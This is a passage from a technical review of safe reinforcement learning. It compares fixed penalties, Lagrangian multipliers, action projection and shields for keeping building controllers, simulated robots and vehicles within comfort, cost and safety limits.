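The change comes at about 0.15, the estimated shadow price. Below that value, the energy saved by letting a room get too cold counts for more in the score than the lost comfort.

The planner with a weight of 1,000 has more than 800 times the comfort loss of the hard constraint. The 28% difference in its favor arises because the new score gives comfort very little weight. If the operator values comfort that little, the penalty is right and the hard constraint wastes energy. But if the comfort band is an operational limit, a score that rewards breaking it has the wrong weight, and a better result on that score doesn't justify cold rooms.

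Designers choose quite different weights. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) gives default weights for the same simulator of 0.2 for comfort and 0.4 each for energy and carbon. Halving these weights, so that energy and carbon count 0.2 each, gives a comfort weight of 0.1, which would be below the crossover at 0.15. The comparison is loose because that reward uses a bounded comfort loss, and an agent trained with those weights had no comfort violations. Still, a designer could easily set the comfort weight above or below the shadow price without knowing it.

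A low comfort weight doesn't necessarily save energy either. In their 2024 experiments, Goldfeder and colleagues found that too much weight on energy and carbon can lead the agent to turn down the hot water. The zones then need more air to replace the missing heat, and the fans use much more electricity later.

### Three ways to train the policy

The planner solves the control problem afresh at every step. A learned policy has to discover through training that the limit matters, and here the choice of treatment made a larger difference. Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to set the airflow and heating of each zone, while the planner's search continued to choose the settings of the central air units. They compared three treatments of the comfort limit:

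- With a fixed penalty, the reward was simply the challenge's score.
- With a Lagrangian penalty, the comfort part of the reward had a multiplier that started at 1 and rose as long as the comfort loss in training was above a ceiling of 0.3 thousandths per step.
- With projection, a kind of action filter, the software replaced each proposed action with the nearest one that the zone model predicted would keep the zone within its band. The reward was again the challenge's score.

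All the policies received the same information from the zone model. They trained on six scenarios, and the researchers tested them on the first seven days of four others. The table gives the total loss, with the comfort part in brackets, again in thousandths per step. The first three rows average three runs, and the last two average two separate, longer runs.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
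|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The fixed-penalty policy never learned to meet the limit. Its comfort loss fell at first, but after 3 million steps it was back to about where it started. The comfort weight of 0.6 is well above the estimated shadow price, so the penalty wasn't too small. The policy had thirteen times the discomfort of the Lagrangian policy, but its energy and carbon loss (the total minus the comfort part) was only 2% lower, at 25.9 compared with 26.4.

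Chen and colleagues conjecture that the learning signal was too weak. All the zones share one reward per step, which dilutes the effect of a violation in any single zone, and the growing multiplier in the Lagrangian version would counteract this. The results of Liebeskind and colleagues fit the conjecture. Their house has only one zone, so this dilution can't occur, and agents with a fixed penalty did learn to heat it. At the largest of the twelve penalty weights, the agents used about as much energy as the planner but had twice its comfort violation.

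That study also suggests that the Lagrangian version may have outperformed the fixed penalty because of the size of its weight, not because the weight adapted. Liebeskind and colleagues trained some agents with a fixed weight of 100 and others with a Lagrangian multiplier that could rise to 100. The fixed weight led to smaller violations with both learning algorithms they tried, but somewhat higher energy use. In the challenge, the multiplier had reached 61 in one run and 50 in the other by the end of training. A run with a fixed multiplier of 50 would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues report none.

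The policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty ended with the lowest total loss, although its two runs differed a lot, at 21 and 35. Between 1.2 and 3 million steps, its comfort loss rose again in the test scenarios, from 0.6 to 1.6, while it kept falling in training. The policy seems to be increasingly overfitting its six training scenarios, though two runs are too few to be sure. The final 1.6 is more than five times the ceiling of 0.3. Even in training, the policy met the ceiling only when the simulated building was almost empty, which is why the multiplier kept rising.

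The projected policy kept the comfort loss below 0.3 in every test, including the first. None of the other policies achieved this at any training length in the table. The Lagrangian policy is therefore the best after long training if comfort is one part of a score, but only the projected policy is adequate if comfort is a limit.

The projected policy's energy use improved at first, then worsened from about 1.3 million steps until the total loss was nearly as high as at the start. Chen and colleagues ruled out their restart of the optimiser at 1.2 million steps as the cause, because the decline was gradual and did not begin at the restart. They also ruled out an increase in random exploration, which was shrinking, and the choice of the four test scenarios, because energy and carbon losses also rose by 50 to 80% in the training scenarios. They suggest one possible cause is that the training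 algorithm credits the action the policy proposed, while the building receives the corrected one.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a closely related problem they call action aliasing. Projection turns many forbidden actions into the same permitted action, so they all earn the same reward and the training algorithm can't tell a proposal slightly outside the limit from one far outside. This could explain why a policy stops improving, but less clearly why it would get worse. Markgraf and colleagues also rely on an earlier proof that crediting the proposed action gives the right learning signal on average, at least for some algorithms similar to the one in the challenge. That makes the suggested cause somewhat less likely.

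A common remedy for aliasing is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues found that it helped a similar algorithm in three of four tasks, though only slightly in the one that weighed indoor temperature against electricity cost. Chen and colleagues used no such penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented the decline.

The ranking of the three treatments is tentative. After 400,000 steps, total losses still overlapped across treatments, and results beyond that point come from only two runs per treatment, four test scenarios and one simulator. The Lagrangian results also depend on the chosen ceiling and on how fast the multiplier rises. On the competition's hidden buildings, policies trained for 1.2 million steps had losses of 0.0585 with the fixed penalty, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0354 with the Lagrangian method. Even the lowest of these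 is about three times the planner's loss, so the ranking may differ for policies that have learned the task well.

### Limits that no action can meet

On a winter morning a building may be at 16 °C when people start to arrive, and the equipment cannot heat it to the 20 °C limit within five minutes. A penalty still works because it is smaller at 17 °C than at 16 °C, so the controller gets as close to the limit as the penalty's weight makes worthwhile. Engineers call this graceful degradation. With a hard constraint, the control problem has no solution, so someone has to decide in advance what the controller should do instead. *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC* argues that hard constraints can make a controller too cautious even when a solution exists, and proposes a penalty-based design that still behaves optimally whenever the controller can meet all the limits.

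When no action meets the limit, Chen and colleagues use different rules for the planner and the learned policy. The planner first makes the violation as small as possible and only then considers cost, as if the penalty weight were infinite. The projection lets the policy's action through unchanged, so the correction switches off just when the zone can't get back into its band. Comfort loss still stayed low in the tests, but an operator who reads "hard constraint" in a specification would probably not expect the correction to switch off.

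A hard constraint also applies only to the temperatures the model predicts. The planner with the hard constraint still had some comfort loss, almost four times as much in the new buildings as in the training ones. An auditor could find such breaches by comparing a temperature log with the band. To judge whether they were avoidable, the auditor would also need to know what the equipment could have done at the time and which rule applied when the equipment couldn't meet the limit.

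Setting a limit that no policy can meet can drive the penalty weight to its maximum during training. In the study by Liebeskind and colleagues, a run can start with the house outside its comfort band, and the house has no cooling, so some violations are unavoidable. The researchers nevertheless set the ceiling on violations to zero for the agents with a Lagrangian penalty. The multiplier could then only rise, and in all ten runs it reached the maximum of 100 that they had set, so in practice these agents trained with a penalty weight of about 100. These agents used 30 to 33% more energy than agents with a fixed weight of 2, and the size of that difference depends on the chosen maximum. A ceiling above zero would let the multiplier settle, but as Liebeskind and colleagues point out, it would no longer require the house to stay within the band at every step.

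## Simulated robots: a ceiling on average cost

In the building experiments, the policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty had the lowest total loss, but its discomfort in new buildings was more than five times the ceiling. Researchers have tested the same method for longer on simulated robots, usually with a ceiling on the average cost of a run. In a 2026 comparison, the best method met this ceiling on every task in the simulator where it trained. But a policy can exceed the ceiling at the end of training even if the average cost over training met it, and a policy that meets the ceiling in training may exceed it under other conditions.

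### Training under a ceiling

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. Each step produces a reward r and, separately, a cost c. The task is to find a policy that solves:

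maximise J(r), subject to: J(c) ≤ d

J(r) is the expected total reward of a run, J(c) is its expected total cost, and d is the ceiling. Some versions use averages per step or give later steps less weight. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own ceiling.

The Lagrangian method combines the two totals into one score:

score = J(r) − λ × (J(c) − d)

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight that changes during training. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a version of the following loop:

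1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the policy to increase the total of r − λ × c.
3. Set the new multiplier to λ + η × (measured cost − d), or to zero if that is negative.
4. Repeat.

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. With a ceiling of 25 and a step size of 0.01, a measured cost of 35 raises the multiplier by 0.1, and a cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. Tessler and colleagues make the multiplier change more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each new value. With a step size of zero, the multiplier stays constant and the method becomes an ordinary fixed penalty.

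### Two actions and a multiplier that never settles

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the average cost may not exceed 0.3. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p. The best policy therefore chooses A 30% of the time.

With a fixed weight w on cost, the average score is p × (1 − w). The best policy is "always A" if w is below 1 and "always B" if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, every policy scores zero. As with the warehouse robot, no fixed weight makes the right mixture score higher than every other policy.

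Now let the multiplier start at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and let the agent always adopt the best policy for the current multiplier (and play B in a tie). Each round of A raises the multiplier by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07, and each round of B lowers it by 0.03. The agent plays A for the first 15 rounds, which brings the multiplier to 1.05. After that, it repeats the same ten rounds forever:

| Round of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
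|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Action | B | B | A | B | B | B | A | B | B | A |

The agent plays A in three of every ten rounds, so its average cost approaches the ceiling of 0.3, reaching 0.31 after 1,000 rounds and 0.301 after 10,000. But no single round uses the best policy. If training stops in round 3, 7 or 10 of the cycle, the saved policy always plays A and has an average cost of 1, more than three times the ceiling. If training stops in any other round, the saved policy earns no reward.

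A neural network that learns in small steps would change its share of A gradually rather than jump between extremes. The share would still rise whenever the multiplier is below 1 and fall whenever the multiplier is above 1, so the share can pass through 30% repeatedly without staying there.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in a patrol task. An agent moves between three areas and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas and as much as possible in the third. The best policy chooses at random between the two moves available in each area. In a run of 400,000 training rounds, the agent met both requirements on average while its policy kept switching between extremes. The policy also reacted late to one multiplier, which passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds. The policy did not switch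 until about 390,000, and the delay made the breach larger. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that, in general, one can't stop such a method at some round and claim that the current policy is close to the best.

Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training, based on the costs the software measures in use. The policy receives the multiplier as an input and learns to act well for any value of it. They prove that the agent then meets its limits in the long run, with a reward close to the best possible. An auditor who watched only a short stretch could still find the agent well over its ceiling. Another option is to save many policies during training and draw one at random each time, but storing that many neural networks is impractical.

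A third remedy is to damp the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues recommend a controller that adds a term proportional to the current difference between cost and ceiling. In the two-action example, the weight becomes λ + k × (p − 0.3), where k is a positive constant. With λ at 1, a share of A above 30% raises the weight above 1 and makes A less attractive, while a share below 30% does the opposite. The policy can now settle at 30%, but the operator has another setting to tune, k.

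### What the zero-duality-gap theorem guarantees

For each value of the multiplier, the highest achievable score is an upper bound on the reward of any policy that meets the ceiling. In the two-action example, multipliers of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 give bounds of 1, 0.65, 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest bound, 0.3, equals the reward of the best permitted policy, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero.

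Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for ceilings on expected total cost if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every ceiling with room to spare. The main step of the proof is that for any two policies, some third policy achieves any given blend of their rewards and costs. If one policy earns 10 at a cost of 40 and another earns 4 at a cost of 10, then some policy earns 7 at a cost of 25. The graph of the best reward against the ceiling is therefore concave, so every point on it maximizes some weighted sum of reward and cost, though it may tie with other points. A neural network that can closely approximate any policy loses little, though the possible loss grows the further ahead the agent looks.

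The theorem guarantees that some multiplier gives the right best score, but training with that multiplier may not produce the right policy, since other policies may have the same score. In the two-action example, every policy has the same score at a weight of 1. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that finding the best policy for a given multiplier is intractable in general, but they argue that multiplier-based training converges to the optimal solution under mild conditions. Two years later, the same four researchers published the patrol task, in which such training doesn't converge to an optimal policy.

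### One weight on six robots

Tessler and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive penalty weights on six simulated robots that learn to move forward. To make the motors last longer, they limited average torque, the turning force on the joints, to 25% of the maximum. The table gives torque and reward without a penalty, with a fixed weight of 0.1, and with an adaptive weight.

| Robot | No penalty: torque | Reward | Weight 0.1: torque | Reward | Adaptive: torque | Reward |
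|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94 | 32.8% | 17 | 24.0% | 73 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617 | 28.5% | 1,152 | 24.3% | 606 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313 | 16.6% | 1,012 | 15.2% | 1,032 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2,990 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,611 | 15.7% | 866 | 26.0% | 1,139 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3,364 | 13.6% | 824 | 25.2% | 592 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, Ant met the limit and kept most of its reward, but Swimmer and Humanoid exceeded the limit and HalfCheetah stopped earning any reward. A larger weight isn't a safe default either, because with a weight of 100, Humanoid used 30.5% torque, more than with no penalty, and earned a reward of only 119.

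The adaptive weight brought all six robots close to the limit, but only three under it. Tessler and colleagues describe the other three as nearly feasible, which may be good enough for motor wear but would not be for a strict limit. On Walker2d, the adaptive weight did worse than no penalty at all. The robot met the limit without a penalty, but with the adaptive weight it earned less than a fifth as much reward and slightly exceeded the limit.

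### Safety Gym: the results of 2019

The standard tests for these methods go back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, released in November 2019 and described in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. It has three robots: the two-wheeled Car, the four-legged Doggo, and Point, which slides and turns on a flat surface. Each has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. Circles on the ground mark areas to avoid, and depending on the task, the robot must also avoid fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving obstacles. Each combination of robot and task has two difficulty levels with hazards, which makes 18 tests. The layout changes at random in every run, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

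A run lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with any unsafe contact adds 1 to the run's cost. Ray and colleagues set the ceiling at an average cost of 25 per run, so a robot could be in unsafe contact for up to 2.5% of steps on average. They compared two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a Lagrangian multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates its penalty weight from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 tests, relative to PPO without a limit.

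| Method | Reward | Cost above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO, no limit | 109% | 113% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |
| PPO with multiplier | 24% | 2.6% |
| TRPO with multiplier | 33% | 1.8% |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly met the ceiling but gave up most of the reward. CPO kept much more reward but exceeded the ceiling on almost every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. They also proposed ranking any agent that exceeds the ceiling below every agent that meets it. Under that rule, CPO's extra reward can't make up for exceeding the ceiling.

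Reward varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. TRPO with a multiplier earned 57% of the reference reward with Point but 5% with Doggo, and PPO with a multiplier earned nothing with Doggo. Both algorithms had trained Doggo to walk when there was no limit. A robot that barely moves has little unsafe contact, so it can meet the ceiling without doing its task, like the parked car in the driving example.

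### Where results stood in 2026

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve methods on Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark with similar tasks. It used nine tasks and again set the ceiling at 25. In five of them, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for going too fast. The other four are goal and button tasks with the Point and Car robots.

The paper's own method, CSPO, addresses the delay in the multiplier. Whenever the cost exceeds the ceiling, CSPO adds an extra term to the penalty weight, then removes it once the cost is back under the ceiling. The term grows with the violation, but it is smaller where a slight change in the policy has a large effect on cost, because a strong correction there would overshoot. The table compares CSPO with PPO and a plain multiplier.

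| Task | PPO with multiplier: reward | Cost | CSPO: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 | 24.3 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 | 25.5 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 | 24.6 | 2,008 | 15.5 |
| Hopper | 607 | 22.6 | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 64 | 30.5 | 91 | 4.8 |
| Car, buttons | 0.5 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 23.4 |
| Car, goals | 27.7 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| Point, buttons | 9.1 | 24.1 | 10.2 | 24.4 |
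| Point, goals | 21.8 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

CSPO kept average cost below the ceiling of 25 on all nine tasks, and the plain multiplier did so on five. Most of the plain multiplier's misses were small, and with only five training runs per task, some of its misses and successes could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for its cost was entirely below 25 on only one task, Point with goals, while CSPO's was entirely below 25 on all nine.

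Among the other methods, EPO, which adapts its penalty with a separate neural network, met the ceiling on eight tasks and exceeded it by 0.2 on the ninth, but it earned less than CSPO on all but one task. IPO, which uses a penalty that rises steeply near the ceiling, met the ceiling on only one task. On HalfCheetah, an older method called FOCOPS stayed under the ceiling and earned 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

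Some of the problems from 2019 remain open. On the button task with Car, CSPO stayed within the cost ceiling but earned only 0.7 points, compared with 10.2 for Point on the same kind of task. None of the nine tasks uses Doggo. Belouadah and colleagues also set CSPO's correction strength to 0.85 for the speed tasks and 0.3 for the others, so the operator still has a setting to tune.

The costs in the table are interquartile means over the last 100 rounds of training, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This makes comparisons between algorithms more stable, but an operator deploying one saved policy also needs to know about the highest quarter. On three of the speed tasks, CSPO took an average of 2 to 7 rounds to get back under the ceiling after a breach, depending on the task and how sensitive the cost was to policy changes. A policy saved during one of those rounds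 would exceed the ceiling.

### The argument for stating a ceiling

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should use constraints instead of fixed penalties for any non-negotiable requirement. The first of their three premises is that the two approaches solve different problems when the objective or the constraint is non-convex, as is usually the case in deep learning. In their small example, shown here with a ceiling of 0.6, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.6. The best choice is x = 0.64, where cos x is 0.8. A fixed penalty with weight c changes the task to minimising cos x + c × sin x. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, where cos x is 1, its highest value. At c = 1 these two answers tie, so no weight gives 0.64. The Lagrangian method with damped updates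 found the right x at every ceiling they tried, while the undamped version doesn't converge on this problem.

The premise is weaker in reinforcement learning than in the rest of deep learning. If policies can randomise freely, the zero-duality-gap theorem guarantees that, at some weight, no policy scores higher than the best permitted one. But other policies may tie with it, and the operator can't tell from the score which of them to use, so the practical difficulty remains.

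The second premise concerns the effort of finding a penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to find one that made half of a network's parameters zero. Two runs bracketed the target and five narrowed the range. A constrained method can solve the same problem in one run. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the constrained method's multiplier. None of the weights came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate at the target, while the closest penalized one overshot it and was 74% accurate. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight. The constrained runs took 2 to 5% longer.

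According to the third premise, a penalty makes it easy to abandon a requirement unnoticed. Suppose a developer must keep the gap between a classifier's error rates for two groups at zero. If the developer lowers the penalty weight, the gap can grow in exchange for accuracy, and readers of a report that gives only accuracy won't see the increase. If the developer instead states a ceiling on the gap, others can check whether the classifier meets it, and raising the ceiling visibly changes the problem.

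The robot benchmarks support this point. Because Belouadah and colleagues state a ceiling of 25, a reader can see which methods exceeded it and by how much. This benefit comes from publishing the number, not from the training method. A developer could keep a ceiling secret, or train with a penalty and publish a target alongside its weight. Constrained training at least requires the developer to choose a number.

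Ramirez and colleagues answer five objections to their position:

- Some quantities are preferences with no natural threshold, and a penalty suits them better. They agree, and limit their argument to requirements that aren't negotiable.
- Penalties are simple and fit existing software. They reply that the Lagrangian method needs few changes to it.
- A moderately tuned penalty often works well enough. They reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.
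- Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies need tuning of their own. They accept this, but see it as a reason to improve the methods. In their view, a penalty only moves the difficulty into the choice of weight.
- A limit met on training data may not hold on new data. They reply that penalties have the same weakness.

The fourth objection seems to be the most serious for robots. An operator who saves one policy from an oscillating run may get one that breaks the cost ceiling. Ramirez and colleagues are right that a badly chosen step size doesn't change the problem being solved, but stating the problem correctly doesn't guarantee that the saved policy stays under the ceiling.

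Their criticism does not apply to penalties on the violation alone, such as the exact penalty in the building case. In the two-action example, the score with such a penalty is p − w × (the amount by which p exceeds 0.3). With w = 2, always playing A scores 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, never playing it scores 0, and playing it 30% of the time scores 0.3, the highest possible. Such a penalty is harder to apply here than in a building because the violation depends on the policy's average cost, which the training software must estimate from many runs.

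### When the dynamics change

A ceiling on expected cost applies to the conditions in which the software measured that cost. Suppose the agent with two actions has learned to play A 30% of the time, but A costs 1.5 in use instead of 1. The policy doesn't change, so its average cost rises to 0.45 and nothing corrects it. If the multiplier kept running in use, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose, it would rise faster after each A and reduce the share of A to 20%, returning the average cost to 0.3. This works only if the operator can measure costs in use and can tolerate the breaches that drive the correction.

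In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested trained policies under such a change, using simulated diabetes patients instead of robots. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, and the cost rises with the predicted risk from low or high blood sugar. Patients differ in ways the agent can't observe, such as their sensitivity to insulin. Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight constrained algorithms, for three age groups and three combinations of diabetes type and treatment. Policies that met their constraints on the training patients often broke safety requirements on new ones. This happened across age groups, diabetes types and families of algorithms, so the problem probably isn't specific to one training method.

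Filtering the policies' recommendations during use increased the time that blood sugar stayed in its target range by 13 to 14% for CPO and for PPO with a multiplier. The trained policies therefore had considerable room for improvement, but this figure doesn't measure how much their performance fell on new patients, and the experiment doesn't show that fixed penalties would have worked better on those patients.

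Another approach is to train for a range of conditions. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) requires a policy to meet its limit under the worst dynamics within a set distance of the simulator's. The algorithm improves the reward while the estimated worst-case cost is low enough, and otherwise tries to reduce that cost. In experiments, the resulting policies stayed within the limit when the researchers disturbed the dynamics. The guarantee covers only changes within the chosen distance, so an operator has to judge in advance how wrong the simulator might be, and an auditor would also need to see the distance chosen.

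### Rare and severe violations

An average ceiling limits the total cost but not how that cost is spread across runs. For example, two robots could both meet the Safety Gym ceiling of 25 in different ways. The first makes unsafe contact on 25 separate steps of every 1,000-step run. The second incurs no cost in 39 out of 40 runs but spends the entire fortieth run in a danger zone, so its average cost is 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25. If the danger zone were a hot surface that the robot could cross briefly but not survive for a whole run, the second robot would destroy itself once every 40 runs.

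In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticise expected-cost limits for treating infrequent severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each run and averaging it over runs. This average is 1 for the first robot and 25 for the second. Ray and colleagues mention another measure, the average cost of the worst runs. Over the worst 5%, it is 25 for the first robot and 500 for the second.

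By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each step with unsafe contact, however hard the contact is, so a robot that brushes past a vase for two steps incurs a higher cost than one that smashes it in a single step. With a ceiling on this cost, training favours short, violent contact over long, gentle contact whenever the short contact also saves time. Ray and colleagues report a related objection to constrained training in general, that a badly designed cost function only relocates the problem of specifying safe behaviour. They reply that developers could learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also expect a rule such as "do not strike a person" to carry over to new tasks better than a reward would.

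An operator could cap the highest single-step cost in a run instead of the total. The robot that smashes the vase would then fail, provided the cost reflected the force of the contact. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show that the duality gap may be nonzero for such a limit, even in a problem with only two states. The blending argument behind the theorem fails because the highest cost, unlike the total, isn't a sum over steps. A multiplier applied directly to a peak limit may therefore miss the best permitted policy, so they use a different training method.

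Setting the average ceiling to zero would rule out every violation, including severe ones, but it makes training difficult. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, note that with a ceiling near zero, agents often either stop improving or end up above it. A run may contain thousands of steps, and one bad step is enough to break the limit, so it is hard to identify the action at fault during training. This may also explain why agents in the ROSARL experiments kept colliding under constrained algorithms with a ceiling of zero.

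Zhang and colleagues require the predicted total future cost to stay within 0.1 at every state the agent visits. Later costs count for less, but an unsafe step has a cost of 1, so an agent certain to take one within the next 100 steps would still exceed the limit and have to change course beforehand. They found that training alone rarely produces a policy with no violations, so their method also corrects the policy's actions while it runs. It moves each action in small increments towards lower predicted cost until the action meets the limit or the method reaches a maximum number of corrections.

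## Action filters: changed machines and a live cooling plant

An action filter can enforce a limit at every step, but only while its model of the machine is accurate enough. In a 2026 experiment with a simulated vehicle, a filter built for strong brakes failed to prevent crashes after the researchers weakened the brakes. Giving the filter the new braking force stopped the crashes. At two real cooling plants, a learned agent with a filter cut energy use by 9% and 13%, but its engineers spent much of their effort specifying the limits correctly.

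### Predicting an action and correcting it

The projection in the building experiments moved each forbidden action to the nearest permitted one. An early and very simple filter that does the same is the safety layer that Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed for machines such as robots and data-centre cooling units. Its model is:

predicted value = current value + g · a

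Here a is the list of control settings and g is a list of how strongly each setting affects the value. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A small neural network estimates g from logged data. If the predicted value exceeds the limit C, the layer changes the action to:

a − λ × g, where λ = (predicted value − C) ÷ (g · g)

Suppose a server room is at 24 °C with a limit of 25 °C, and the policy proposes turning the fans down by 1 unit and the chilled water down by 0.5. Turning the fans down by one unit warms the room by 1 °C, and turning the water down by one unit warms it by 2 °C, so the predicted temperature is 26 °C, which is 1 °C over the limit. Since g · g = 1² + 2² = 5, λ is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The layer therefore turns the fans down by only 0.8 and the water by only 0.1, which brings the prediction to 25 °C. It corrects the proposed water change by twice as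 much as the fan change because each unit of water has twice the effect.

The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time and that correcting the current action is early enough to prevent a violation. Moving objects take time to stop, so Dalal and colleagues set the limits slightly inside the real ones. For a ball that had to stay between 0 and 1, for example, they set the limits at 0.1 and 0.9.

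They compared the layer with a reward penalty for coming too close to a wall, in four simulated tasks with a ball or a spaceship. They tried six sizes for the zone where the penalty applied, with ten training runs for each. Every size led to violations, and the best size differed between tasks without a clear pattern. No run with the safety layer had a violation, and the spaceship learned its tasks only with the layer.

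This comparison somewhat favours the layer. Dalal and colleagues tuned the width of the penalty zone but not the size of the penalty, so a much larger penalty, like the one in ROSARL, might have done better. The layer also needed data from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and an episode ended early if it broke a limit. The count of zero violations excludes this data collection, which an operator who already has suitable logs could skip.

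### What a shield guarantees

A shield can enforce rules about sequences of events, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues give this example and build the shield from a formal version of the rule and a simplified model of the environment. Their software treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It finds the states from which the machine can keep to the rule forever, and the shield permits only actions that keep the machine in those states.

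For example, a tank might have to hold at least 1 litre at all times. Users draw up to 2 litres a minute and the pump adds 2 litres a minute, but once switched off, the pump must stay off for three minutes. Users could draw 6 litres in that time, so the shield blocks switching off whenever the tank holds less than 7 litres. If the pump were switched off at 6 litres, the tank would stay above its limit for at least two minutes, but it could fall below 1 litre before the pump was allowed to restart.

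The guarantee holds for any policy, even an untrained one, because it depends on the model of the tank and not on how the agent learns. If users start drawing 3 litres a minute, a tank that held 7 litres when the pump went off runs dry in the third minute. The shield's proof is still correct for the tank as modelled, but it no longer applies to the real one.

Designers have to decide what happens when the environment no longer matches the model. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that allows only actions proven safe until the mismatch becomes apparent, then lets the learner also choose potentially unsafe ones. They also point out that a shield computed in advance has to cover every reachable state, which is impractical for large environments. One alternative analyses only the next few steps while the agent is running, but its computing time has no upper bound, so it suits machines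 that can safely wait.

### A vehicle with weaker brakes

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested what happens when the machine changes after the filter was built. Their simulated vehicle has to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed force and steering that keeps the vehicle far enough from each obstacle to brake:

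distance to obstacle ≥ mass × speed² ÷ (2 × braking force)

Speed here means speed towards the obstacle. The researchers trained the policies with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. With these values, the filter keeps a distance of 1 at a speed of 2. The table shows the distance the vehicle would actually need at that speed for some of the other values they tested.

| Vehicle | Mass | Braking force | Distance needed | With the old filter |
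|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 1 | 2 | 1 | Stops just in time |
| Weak brakes | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | Hits the obstacle |
| Heavy load | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 | Hits the obstacle |
| Strong brakes | 1 | 3.5 | 0.57 | Stops with room to spare |
| Light load | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | Stops with room to spare |

With the weak brakes, the vehicle would still be moving at about 1.7 when it reached the obstacle, having lost less than a seventh of its speed. This could happen without any change to the policy.

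Stolz and colleagues propose checking the filter against engineers' other models of the machine. Their consistency condition requires every number the filter relies on to be one that all the other models allow. For the vehicle, the filter and the simulator must agree on braking force, accelerating force and mass. If someone changes one of these numbers in the simulator, a rule copies the new value to the filter. The policy is a neural network and has no such numbers to compare, so Stolz and colleagues propose minimum scores on measures of its behaviour, such as how often it reaches the goal.

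To test this, they varied both forces from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6. They ran five trained policies for 100 episodes at each setting, under four conditions:

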